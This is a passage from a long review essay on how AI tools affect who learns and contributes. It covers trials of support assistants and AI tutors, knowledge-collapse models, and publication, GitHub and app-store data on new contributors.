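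The model gives little indication of whether the former members still matter, because it holds the supply of leaders fixed and assumes that AI never does the leader's job. If some of the 65 members could lead laboratories of their own, cheap AI labour would let more people direct research than ever before, as Altman predicts. If the leader's judgement is rare, most of the members would leave research. Fourie, like OpenAI, warns that AI may take over the work through which people learn judgement.

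### Why people might stop learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this kind of problem across a whole society. Good decisions in the model need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to understand their own case also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution for others. They get almost no reward for adding to general knowledge, so they ignore that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

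AI agents give people accurate advice about their own cases. Each person is better off taking the advice and making less effort, which slows the growth of general knowledge. Cases are hard to interpret without general knowledge, so having less of it makes effort less worthwhile, and people reduce their effort further.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. Suppose society's general knowledge is already low and then halves. The effort needed to maintain what is left falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

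Below 4, more accurate AI still lowers general knowledge, but only to a new stable level. Above 4, collapse is certain once accuracy passes a threshold. Long-run welfare peaks before that threshold, so Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators might deliberately make AI's advice less precise. They find that better ways of sharing what people learn help in every case.

The paper points out that institutions can make effort less elastic, for example by requiring years of medical training. Fields that anyone can enter have no such requirement. If the model is right, the newcomers whom cheap AI tools attract might learn the least, because they don't have to understand the work the tools do for them.

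*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique, objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. It also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and argues that many earlier warnings about technology and thinking resemble this one. The objection about general knowledge is the most damaging, since AI systems have begun to prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate it with a version of their model in which AI generates some knowledge by itself. In that version, knowledge falls to a positive level instead of zero, provided that AI's knowledge isn't a perfect substitute for human learning.

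This correction is less reassuring about human contributions, because if AI makes discoveries while people learn less, the world's knowledge can grow even as fewer people are able to add to it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a drop in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT appeared. That fits their model, but programmers may be learning elsewhere. Stronger evidence against the model would be a field where people rely on accurate AI advice for years and newcomers still learn as much as their predecessors did.

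## Trials that give people AI

Economists can check some of these predictions by giving AI to some people and not others, then measuring who gains. So far they have mostly done this with office jobs and schoolwork, where they can count solved problems or mark exams. Frontier work is harder to study this way because nobody knows in advance how long a discovery should take.

### Novices in customer support

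*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who gave technical support by chat for a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested replies that staff could use, edit or ignore. Some people got it before others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the company may have had reasons for starting with certain people.

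Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more. People with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as people without it who had more than six months. The best staff became slightly faster, but their conversations got slightly worse.

The weaker staff also began to write more like the stronger ones, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant may have passed on the best workers' habits. Some of the learning lasted. When software faults took the assistant offline, people who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially those who had followed its advice most closely. This somewhat eases the concern, raised by Acemoglu and colleagues' model, that people with good advice stop learning.

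More worryingly, the best staff followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, even though this made their work a little worse. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good answers to learn from.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has since run a randomised trial of a similar assistant, which it developed in 2023. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that support staff with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings from customers, but about as many customers as before came back with the same problem within three days. The staff with the lowest ratings before the trial gained most. The top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba's staff handle several chats at once, and the best of them left each customer waiting longer when they used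 the assistant.

Earlier experiments found the same equalising effect. In 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT to people doing professional writing, GitHub Copilot to software engineers building a simple web server, an AI assistant to law students sitting an exam, and GPT-4 to management consultants. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, weaker performers made most of the gains in all four. The consultants did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used models several generations old on short tasks that the researchers chose.

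### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business adviser based on GPT-4 and followed them all for five months (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The adviser had no clear effect on average sales or profits. It made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

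Strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but their judgement differed and they acted on different parts of it. A support worker can usually tell within minutes whether a suggested reply has solved the customer's problem, while an entrepreneur who follows advice to cut prices may not know for months whether it was a mistake.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most. The support studies fit that prediction, but the Kenyan study doesn't, even though its adviser could only make suggestions. Nobody in the model receives bad advice, so nobody needs the judgement to reject it.

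The trial sorted entrepreneurs by how their businesses had been doing. Some of the weaker ones may have had poor judgement, while others may have had plenty of ability but too little money or training to use it. The trial can't separate these groups, so it doesn't show that able people who lack resources would be harmed.

### Agents and open-ended work

Agents carry out whole tasks, so a novice with an agent can produce something that looks like an expert's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a realistic data analysis. Expertise had less effect on whether their work looked complete than on whether it was correct and whether they could defend it. Experts broke the job into steps, steered the agent and questioned its results, while novices accepted and pasted in what it gave them.

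The study was small and had no random assignment, so it only suggests that agents equalise the appearance of work more than its quality. If they do, newcomers may find it harder to win recognition. A funder who can't easily tell a sound proposal from one that only looks sound has more reason to rely on an applicant's record, which newcomers lack.

AI can also slow experts down. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers, working on code they already knew well, were slower with AI than without it. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared.

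The newsletter One Useful Thing argued early on that experts would get the most out of AI, because they can tell good output from bad in their own field and can experiment with little extra effort while doing their usual work. But it also pointed out that experts can share what they find. The founder of a laser cutter company wrote a prompt several pages long that produces attractive job advertisements, and people with no hiring experience can now use it.

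The equalising result therefore still seems to hold for routine work with well-understood answers, but it is doubtful for work in which people have to choose between plausible options, as they do in most inventive work. Better AI could make those choices too. Novices would then catch up with experts again, but neither group would be contributing much.

### The average and the frontier

Helping weaker workers catch up with the average matters much more in customer support than in research. Suppose three people resolve 2, 3 and 4 problems an hour, and an assistant raises the first two to 2.6 and 3.3. Together they resolve 9.9 problems an hour instead of 9, so 10% more customers get help. But if the three are trying to prove a theorem that only someone as able as the third can prove, the assistant makes no difference. A tool that passes on what the best people already do can bring others up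 to their level, but frontier work requires going beyond that level.

Most of these trials also can't show whether a person's contribution matters, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. The definition used here requires comparing a person who has AI with AI alone. Suppose a novice scores 40 on a task and AI alone scores 75. A trial could correctly find that AI raises the novice's score to 75, a large gain, even though the novice added nothing to what AI would have produced alone.

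Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. So when AI was better than the person, adding the person often made the result worse. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's.

### AI tutors in ordinary classes

A tutor aims to make the student more able, so an AI tutor might eventually take someone past what the AI can do. Simo's claim that people learn twice as much from an AI tutor resembles a finding by Kestin and colleagues (2025), who taught Harvard undergraduates one physics lesson in a well-run class and another with an AI tutor. On tests given immediately after each lesson, students gained roughly twice as much with the AI tutor as in the class. However, the study covered only two lessons and didn't compare the AI with a human tutor.

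Trials that compare AI directly with human tutors find smaller differences. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or neither. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. In a British trial described in Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, a Google model drafted replies to pupils under the supervision of human tutors. Those pupils answered 66% of questions on later topics correctly, compared with 61% for pupils who had only human tutors.

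Schools and universities have had more varied results when they put tutors into ordinary courses.

| Place | Students | How they got the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Teachers used it in half of maths lessons | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | About 2,700 pupils in 18 schools | One click away in remedial maths sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
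| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Available alongside their course | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | 7,200 students | Lecturers designed their own tools | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The Sierra Leone result comes from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Teachers introduced each topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Google's AI, and teachers then led a discussion. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates it to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress, which seems so large partly because pupils in poorer countries often learn little in a year. The data are also consistent with any gain from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation set and ran the exams.

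Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Each additional standard deviation of initial skill added 0.195 to the gain.

| Starting position in maths | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.01 |
| 50th percentile | 0.26 |
| 90th percentile | 0.51 |
| 99th percentile | 0.71 |

Google regards this as a problem and says it wants future versions to help weaker pupils most. That is a reasonable aim for a school system, but children who become inventors mostly come from near the top in maths, at least in the American records, so a tutor that widens the gaps within a class could still increase the number of people able to do inventive work. Those at the top of these classes may be a long way behind equally able children in richer countries, so a tutor could have more to teach them. Even if every pupil gained the same 0.26, the share who pass a mark that only 1 in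 100 passed before would nearly double.

The Tennessee trial offers little evidence about such pupils, because it covered only those who were behind in maths. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose school grades to practise on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Pupils gained about as much as other research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Pupils usually didn't ask it for help after making a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil but "most students don't use it that way".

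*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compared sections of the same course at the University of Maryland with and without an AI tutor. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Students with the tutor also participated much less in their course's online activities. The losses were larger for students whose parents hadn't been to university, who are among the people cheap tutoring is supposed to help.

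*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 15% of students used the tutor, so the tutor alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large fall. If the users were 15% of the students offered the tutor, and only they were harmed, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Perhaps other students relaxed because they knew help was available, or the sections differed in some way that random assignment did not even out. The university is holding off on a wider release.

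The positive university result comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Lecturers designed tools for their own courses, such as coaches that answer with questions, exam practice and simulated clients to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or a term later, and counted only supervised exams in which students could not use AI. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations in a comparison of students and by 0.26 in a comparison of classes. The lecturers had agreed to take part and designed the tools themselves, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most lecturers.

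Li and colleagues argue that their result differs from the negative ones because the lecturers were in charge. The Sierra Leone result fits this explanation, since teachers there planned the lessons. So does the weak result in Tennessee, where pupils had to decide for themselves to ask for help. But the four trials also differ in country, age, subject and length, any of which could explain the different results. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) adds support for the explanation. In India, staff who set aside time for Khan Academy and supervised the pupils raised weekly use from 7 minutes to 47, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation.

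If AI tutors depend on supervision to work well, they will help people with unused talent less than you might expect from their low price. A child whose school lacks capable or committed teachers can get the tutor but may have no one to make the class use it. Some exceptionally determined children will manage alone, and AI helps them far more than a library could.

### Practising with AI and working without it

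Students can also do better while they have AI and worse once it is gone. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school pupils access to GPT-4 for maths practice. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, pupils with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that guided them as a tutor would, and they did not do worse on the exam.

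Restricting students' use of AI does not always help them learn more. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a trial in which 334 university students prepared for an exam from a textbook. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it freely did better than those who had to read by themselves first. One possible reason is that a student who gets a confusing page explained still has to learn what is on it, whereas a pupil who gets the answer to a practice problem misses the practice.

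A new researcher who hands every calculation and piece of code to an agent is in much the same position as the pupils who had unrestricted access to AI in Bastani and colleagues' trial. This gives some support to the warning by OpenAI and Fourie that people may not learn judgement.

### A tutor compared with an inventor next door

A chatbot might replace part of what children get from inventors nearby, though only people who invent count as exposure in the strict sense. AI now passes on knowledge of a field well, but a child may also need a role model or a first job.

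The trials give reasons to doubt that an AI tutor would interest a child in inventing. A tutor mostly responds to what a student asks, and in Bell and colleagues' career model, people without exposure to inventing never consider it, so they have no reason to ask a chatbot how to become an inventor. The pupils in Tennessee had a tutor one click away and mostly didn't ask it about the problem they were working on.

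Some of what researchers pass on may also be impossible to put into words. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) uses this as part of its case for training each new generation of researchers even if AI does science better. It cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described science as a tradition that people carry, with skills they can't fully write down. An AI that has learned only from text would miss those skills. But AI systems now do research and learn from the results, so they may acquire unwritten skills of their own, though it is less clear that they could pass these on to a 12-year-old.

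AI could also be designed to start the conversation. In the 19-university trial, eight classes used tools that had students talk to simulated people or organisations, and six used tools that asked students to reflect on how the course related to their own lives. A school could similarly let pupils interview a simulated engineer and ask each pupil what they might want to build. The virtual role model in Del Carpio and Guadalupe's experiment is a reason to try this, but Breda and colleagues' trial is a reason for caution, because its extra careers slides had no effect on girls' choices.

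### Whether AI changes what people want to become

The large tutoring trials measured scores, grades and participation, which don't show whether a student now wants to do research. A Particle News summary, *AI in class changed how students learn, not how they score*, describes a study that came closer to measuring this. It compared sections of a course, and more students in the one that allowed AI expressed interest in careers that use AI heavily. The sample was small, the interest was self-reported, and a career that uses AI may not involve inventing anything.

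Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed one career decision, which was whether to quit. Fewer people left their jobs after the AI assistant was introduced, mainly because new staff stayed longer. That is good for the employer and probably for the staff, who also dealt with fewer angry customers. But staying in a job is not a move towards inventive work, and a tool that makes an ordinary job more pleasant might even keep a talented person there instead of moving to such work.

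A proper test wouldn't need to be much larger than existing trials. Suppose an AI tool drew as many more girls into male-dominated science programmes as the visits did in Breda and colleagues' trial. Researchers would need about 2,000 girls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and more if they assigned whole classes. They could also follow up students who have already taken part in trials. The Tennessee pupils will soon choose high-school courses, and comparing the choices of those in grade levels that did and didn't get the tutor would show whether it changed what they went on to study.

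## Who contributes where AI is in use

Most trials of AI follow a few thousand people at most, for a year or less. Records of scientific papers, computer code and new businesses cover millions of people over many years, so they might show whether AI is bringing in people who wouldn't otherwise have contributed. But the people in these records chose whether to use AI, and those who chose it may already have been more able or ambitious. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on AI in a materials laboratory seemed to avoid this problem, but MIT disowned it in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

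### Careers and topics in science

The longest record comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), whose *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI as a research method. It identified 310,957, fewer than 1 in 100, and most used methods older than chatbots, such as programs that learn to classify images.

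Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Part of this gap would exist even if AI had no effect. If the papers that used AI were chosen at random, a scientist with 20 papers would be about ten times as likely to have one chosen as a scientist with two, so AI users would still look more productive. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

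Junior scientists (those who had not yet led a project) seemed to benefit too. Those who used AI took an expected 7.3 years to become leaders, compared with 8.7 years for the others. They were also more likely to become leaders at all, but the evidence for that is weak, because the difference met only a loose threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.2, where 0.05 is usual), and in only four of the six sciences. The career analysis also leaves out people who were still publishing after 2022, so it can't show how chatbots affect young scientists.

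Teams that used AI had fewer places for beginners.

| Average number per paper | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 |

Junior scientists account for two-thirds of the difference in team size. Projects that analyse existing data may need fewer people than laboratory work, with or without AI. Fewer junior scientists per paper also doesn't necessarily mean fewer overall, since AI users write more papers.

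Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of research by having a language model map papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together. Batches of AI papers spanned a 4.63% narrower range than batches of other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI research was concentrated in areas with plentiful data. Papers that built on the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, and some that did not cite each other were on nearly identical subjects.

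When two teams unknowingly do nearly the same work, each team's contribution matters less, because the other would have produced the result at about the same time. But some of the clustering among papers may only reflect shared vocabulary, since papers that describe neural networks resemble each other even when they study different things.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which covers over a million papers. They call a paper creative if it is both new and widely cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a big difference given an average chance of about 10%. Researchers who applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem did better at introducing new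 concepts. These findings are compatible with the narrowing, because each AI paper can be unusual for its field even if AI papers as a group crowd into the same data-rich topics.

### Writing in a second language

Most leading journals publish in English, which is a barrier for able researchers who write it poorly. Chatbots should lower this barrier more than most others. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) from three large collections, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on older abstracts and chatbot rewrites of them. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper the detector flagged, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

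Output rose by 36% in arXiv, which is mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% in the biology collection bioRxiv, and by 60% in the social science collection SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with rises of 43% in arXiv and 89% in both bioRxiv and SSRN. Researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%.

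These gains shift the balance of published science only moderately. If each group had posted half of the papers on SSRN and everyone then adopted AI, the Asian group's share would rise to 56%.

The estimated gains are probably too high. The method can flag people as AI users only when they post papers, so the apparent date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period, when output would have been high anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also compare authors with their own past, so they can't count people who published for the first time because AI helped them.

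Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, 2025) studied 5.65 million journal articles from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They marked an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained words such as "delve" whose use had at least quadrupled in its field. About 6% of the articles qualified. They measured how closely each article resembled American articles from the same field and year.

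After ChatGPT appeared, the writing style of AI-assisted articles shifted more toward that of American articles than the style of unassisted articles did. The change was largest for teams with no foreign co-authors, from countries whose languages are least like English, and in lower-impact journals. Comparing the two groups over the same years removes trends that affected both, but not differences between the people who used AI and those who didn't. The comparison also measures how people write rather than who gets published, so this convergence is only indirect evidence of new contributors.

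Jeffrey Macher, one of the team, gave an example of their hopes in the Technology Policy Institute interview *Jeff Macher on Generative AI and the Future of Global Research*. He said a Bulgarian physicist with a great idea but poor English could now compete on level terms with Americans. Macher accepts that if journal space is fixed, some people who used to get published no longer will. The physicist's contribution would still matter if the idea is better than the one it displaces.

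Large language models may make science harder for outsiders to read. Lin, Zhao and colleagues analysed 21.36 million abstracts for *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) and found a sharp rise in complex vocabulary in 2024, especially among authors working in non-English-speaking countries. They warn that this could widen the gap between scientific writing and ordinary language. Citizen scientists would then depend more on chatbots to explain papers to them.

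### Who does what in a research team

Publication records show who signed a paper but usually not what each person did. Since 2018, the journal PLOS ONE has consistently listed each author's contributions under 14 standard headings. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) used these lists from 117,211 papers published up to 2025 and grouped the headings into six activities. The table shows five of them and omits funding and resources, which gave no reliable result.

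| Activity | Share of authors taking part, 2018–19 | Change from 2022 to 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 77.8% | −2.7 |
| Ideas and methods | 66.5% | −2.6 |
| Coordination | 39.4% | −1.4 |
| Carrying out the research | 67.7% | −0.9 |
| Data and coding | 39.9% | about 0 |

The changes are small after adjusting for team size, field and the authors' experience. In a team of ten, the fall in ideas and methods amounts to about one fewer person taking part for every four papers. But several of these shares had been steady or rising before ChatGPT, and the number of activities per author also began to fall after 2022. Bianchini and Coroama argue that AI enables more people to do a task while reducing the number each team needs for it. That would qualify the idea of task opening, because a team may not need another person who has become able to do the task.

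The changes appeared almost entirely in new teams, meaning those whose exact combination of authors had never published together. These teams wrote about nine in ten of the papers. This supports the idea that AI caused the changes, since teams can most easily adjust to a new tool when they are first dividing up the work. But established teams wrote only about 15,000 of the papers, so small changes among them would be hard to detect.

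This design does not separate the effects of AI from those of other events well, because ChatGPT became available to everybody at once and left no comparison group. Bianchini and Coroama instead tested whether 2023 to 2025 departed from the linear trend of 2018 to 2021. The pandemic disrupted scientific collaboration during two of those four years, so the trend may be a poor guide to what would have happened without AI.

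In 2018–19, the average PLOS ONE author had first published 19.1 years earlier. By 2024–25 the gap had fallen to 17.6 years, which may mean that more newcomers are contributing. AI could have brought in younger people, but the drop could also reflect a change in which countries or fields submit to the journal. If beginners are joining teams while fewer people help form ideas, they may get less practice in judgement than earlier beginners did.

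### Programmers who gain from AI

Programmers leave a more detailed record than scientists, because the website GitHub stores every change they make to a shared project. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of about 160,000 developers in six countries. They counted commits (saved batches of changes) and followed the same American developers from 2019 to the end of 2024.

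Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. But at the average American rate of use, AI raised experienced developers' commits by 6.2%, while people early in their careers had no statistically significant gain. Experienced developers also started combining software libraries in new ways, which suggests that they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

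The opposite happened in customer support, where the weakest staff gained most. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to interpret AI's code and find its mistakes. A support worker chooses between short suggested replies, while a programmer may have to find an error in code that looks right.

Comparing each developer with their own past removes fixed differences in talent, and comparing developers in the same quarter removes general trends. But someone may use AI more in a quarter when they are busy for other reasons. More importantly for the question of unused talent, the method can't capture people who took up programming only because AI made it possible, since they have no earlier period of programming without it. The arrival of these new developers could matter much more than the 6.2% gain for existing ones, or much less.

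Coding agents became common in the first half of 2025. Within months, developers had used them in an estimated 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects, according to *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). By June 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) described agents as ubiquitous in a sample of new projects, many of them built almost entirely by agents. Some users were extremely active, so a large number of new projects needn't mean many new people.

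Coding agents have increased output far more than earlier tools did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on which AI tools they used, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

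But the gains shrank sharply between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that still need people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of 1 gives the square-root formula from the earlier comparison of how people and AI combine, and an elasticity of 0 means each is useless without the other. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, ten times as much AI effort raises output by only 26%, and a thousand times as much raises it hardly more. Doubling the number of capable people as well would then almost double output. At least up to May 2026, software therefore looked like a field in which more skilled people would still make a big difference. Agents that could also test and release products on their own would weaken that conclusion.

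### New apps and new firms

The number of new apps in Apple's App Store is a rough measure of how many people turn ideas into finished software. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new apps each year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) puts the total for the first half of the year at almost 560,000, which implies more than 320,000 in the second quarter. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports a 60% rise for the first quarter from a different data source, so the size of the increase is less certain than the fact that there was one.

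TechSpot says that professional developers drove the previous peak of 890,000 apps in 2016, and that people with little or no coding experience are driving the current one. If so, AI has removed a barrier. TechSpot's account is hard to confirm because app listings don't record whether the maker can code.

Few people seem to use the new apps. Total downloads rose by 3% in 2025 and by 2% in the first half of 2026. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. TechSpot reports that many of the new apps are poor copies of existing ones, which do not matter as contributions if nobody needed them.

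Total downloads can understate what new apps contribute, though, because people have limited time for apps and a better new one may mostly take users from an old one. An app with 50 devoted users adds almost nothing to the total, yet it may do something for them that no other program would. Altman told Axios about a computer game that would probably be fun only for people who work at OpenAI. A better measure would be the share of new apps that still have regular users a year later, and how many of those came from first-time app makers.

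It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the record number of new American businesses. The Census Bureau counts applications for a tax number, and many applicants never hire anybody or sell much. The national total also has no comparison group. A more informative test would compare industries where AI does a lot of the start-up work, such as online services, with industries where it does little, such as restaurants. If AI caused much of the boom, applications should have grown faster in the first group since 2022, and more of the new firms should have survived.

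### Gaps in use and gaps in benefit

AI can release unused talent only among people who use it. At the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python code that Daniotti and colleagues studied in the United States, 23% to 24% in France and Germany, and 20% in India, which started late but was catching up. China and Russia lagged, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic block access there. None of these six countries is low-income. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) note that cheap AI could give researchers at poorer institutions abilities that only elite laboratories used to have, but that many still lack reliable electricity and internet access. Most AI systems also work best in English.

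AI use is now common among researchers. Bianchini and Coroama cite a 2026 survey by the publisher Wiley of more than 2,400 researchers worldwide, in which 84% said they used AI tools. They also cite OpenAI's figures on how scientists used ChatGPT in June and July 2026. More than 35% of research requests concerned reading and learning, over 30% writing, and about 7% ideas and hypotheses. Scientists were therefore mostly not yet asking AI to choose their questions, though that may change as the models improve.

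The evidence on women is mixed. Daniotti and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how much AI they used to code, although they had to infer gender from first names. But Filimonovic and colleagues cite a study of SSRN papers in which men's output rose more than women's with AI. Similarly, new programmers used AI more than experienced ones but gained less. Equal access therefore doesn't guarantee equal benefit, and surveys that measure only whether people use AI will miss much of the inequality.

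Bell and colleagues found that the largest gaps in who becomes an inventor were between richer and poorer families. None of these studies can measure those gaps, because GitHub accounts and author lists don't record what someone's parents earned. Researchers could link either one to tax records, as Bell and colleagues did with patents, to see whether people from poorer families make up a larger share of those who began publishing or programming after 2022.

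### The recognition problem

Editors and funders receive more than they can read carefully, and one of their shortcuts has been to judge work by the quality of its writing. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of the writing in preprints with a standard score based on sentence and word length. Among preprints written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be accepted by a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to be accepted. Polished writing is no longer a sign of strong work, because AI can make weak work sound expert.

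An invented example shows how this could hurt newcomers. A journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 are strong, and its reviewers can read 260. Well-known institutions send 200 of the papers, 50 of them strong. The other 800 also include 50 strong ones. Before AI, 80% of strong papers and 20% of weak ones are well written, whoever sends them. After AI, all 1,000 are.

| How the editors choose 260 papers | Strong papers that get a review | Of these, from lesser-known institutions |
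|---|---|---|
| Good writing, before AI | 80 | 40 |
| At random, after AI | 26 | 13 |
| Well-known institutions first, after AI | 54 | 4 |

Once the quality of the writing no longer helps editors identify strong papers, they find twice as many by relying on status as by choosing at random, so they have a good reason to rely on it even if they aren't prejudiced against unknown authors. But the number of strong papers from lesser-known institutions that get reviewed falls from 40 to 4. The example overstates how well the old system worked, because poor English also hid good work by unknown authors. Even if only 20 of their 50 strong papers had been well written, though, five times as many would have been reviewed under the old system as under the new one.

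Kusumegi and colleagues predict a return to status, but they didn't measure one. There is some evidence for the first step. Macher says editors now find it harder to reject weak papers without review, because the writing no longer shows that they are weak, so they send more papers to reviewers. Macher needs at least a day to review a paper, so a wave of well-written weak papers quickly uses up the time of the people who could recognise a good one.

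Careful readers can still tell complex prose from good research. Kusumegi and colleagues checked their result on 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, along with 28,000 reviews. Reviewers gave AI-assisted papers lower marks when the prose was more complex. These reviewers had read the papers, but an editor making a first selection often has not.

Ding and colleagues cite evidence from the US National Institutes of Health that AI-assisted proposals were more likely to win funding, although they differed less from earlier research. If this holds elsewhere, good writing still helps applicants win grants. An applicant with an unusual idea and no track record might then lose out both to established researchers and to polished proposals for safer work.

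AI may also help unknown researchers get read. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv papers that people reached through Bing with those they reached through Google. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, Bing users began to open more books, newer papers and papers with fewer citations. This is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose when to adopt AI, because Microsoft set the date, but the chatbot may also have attracted different users to Bing. Authors who adopted AI in their own writing also cited slightly less famous work, by about 2%, which runs against the fear that AI sends everyone to the same few papers.

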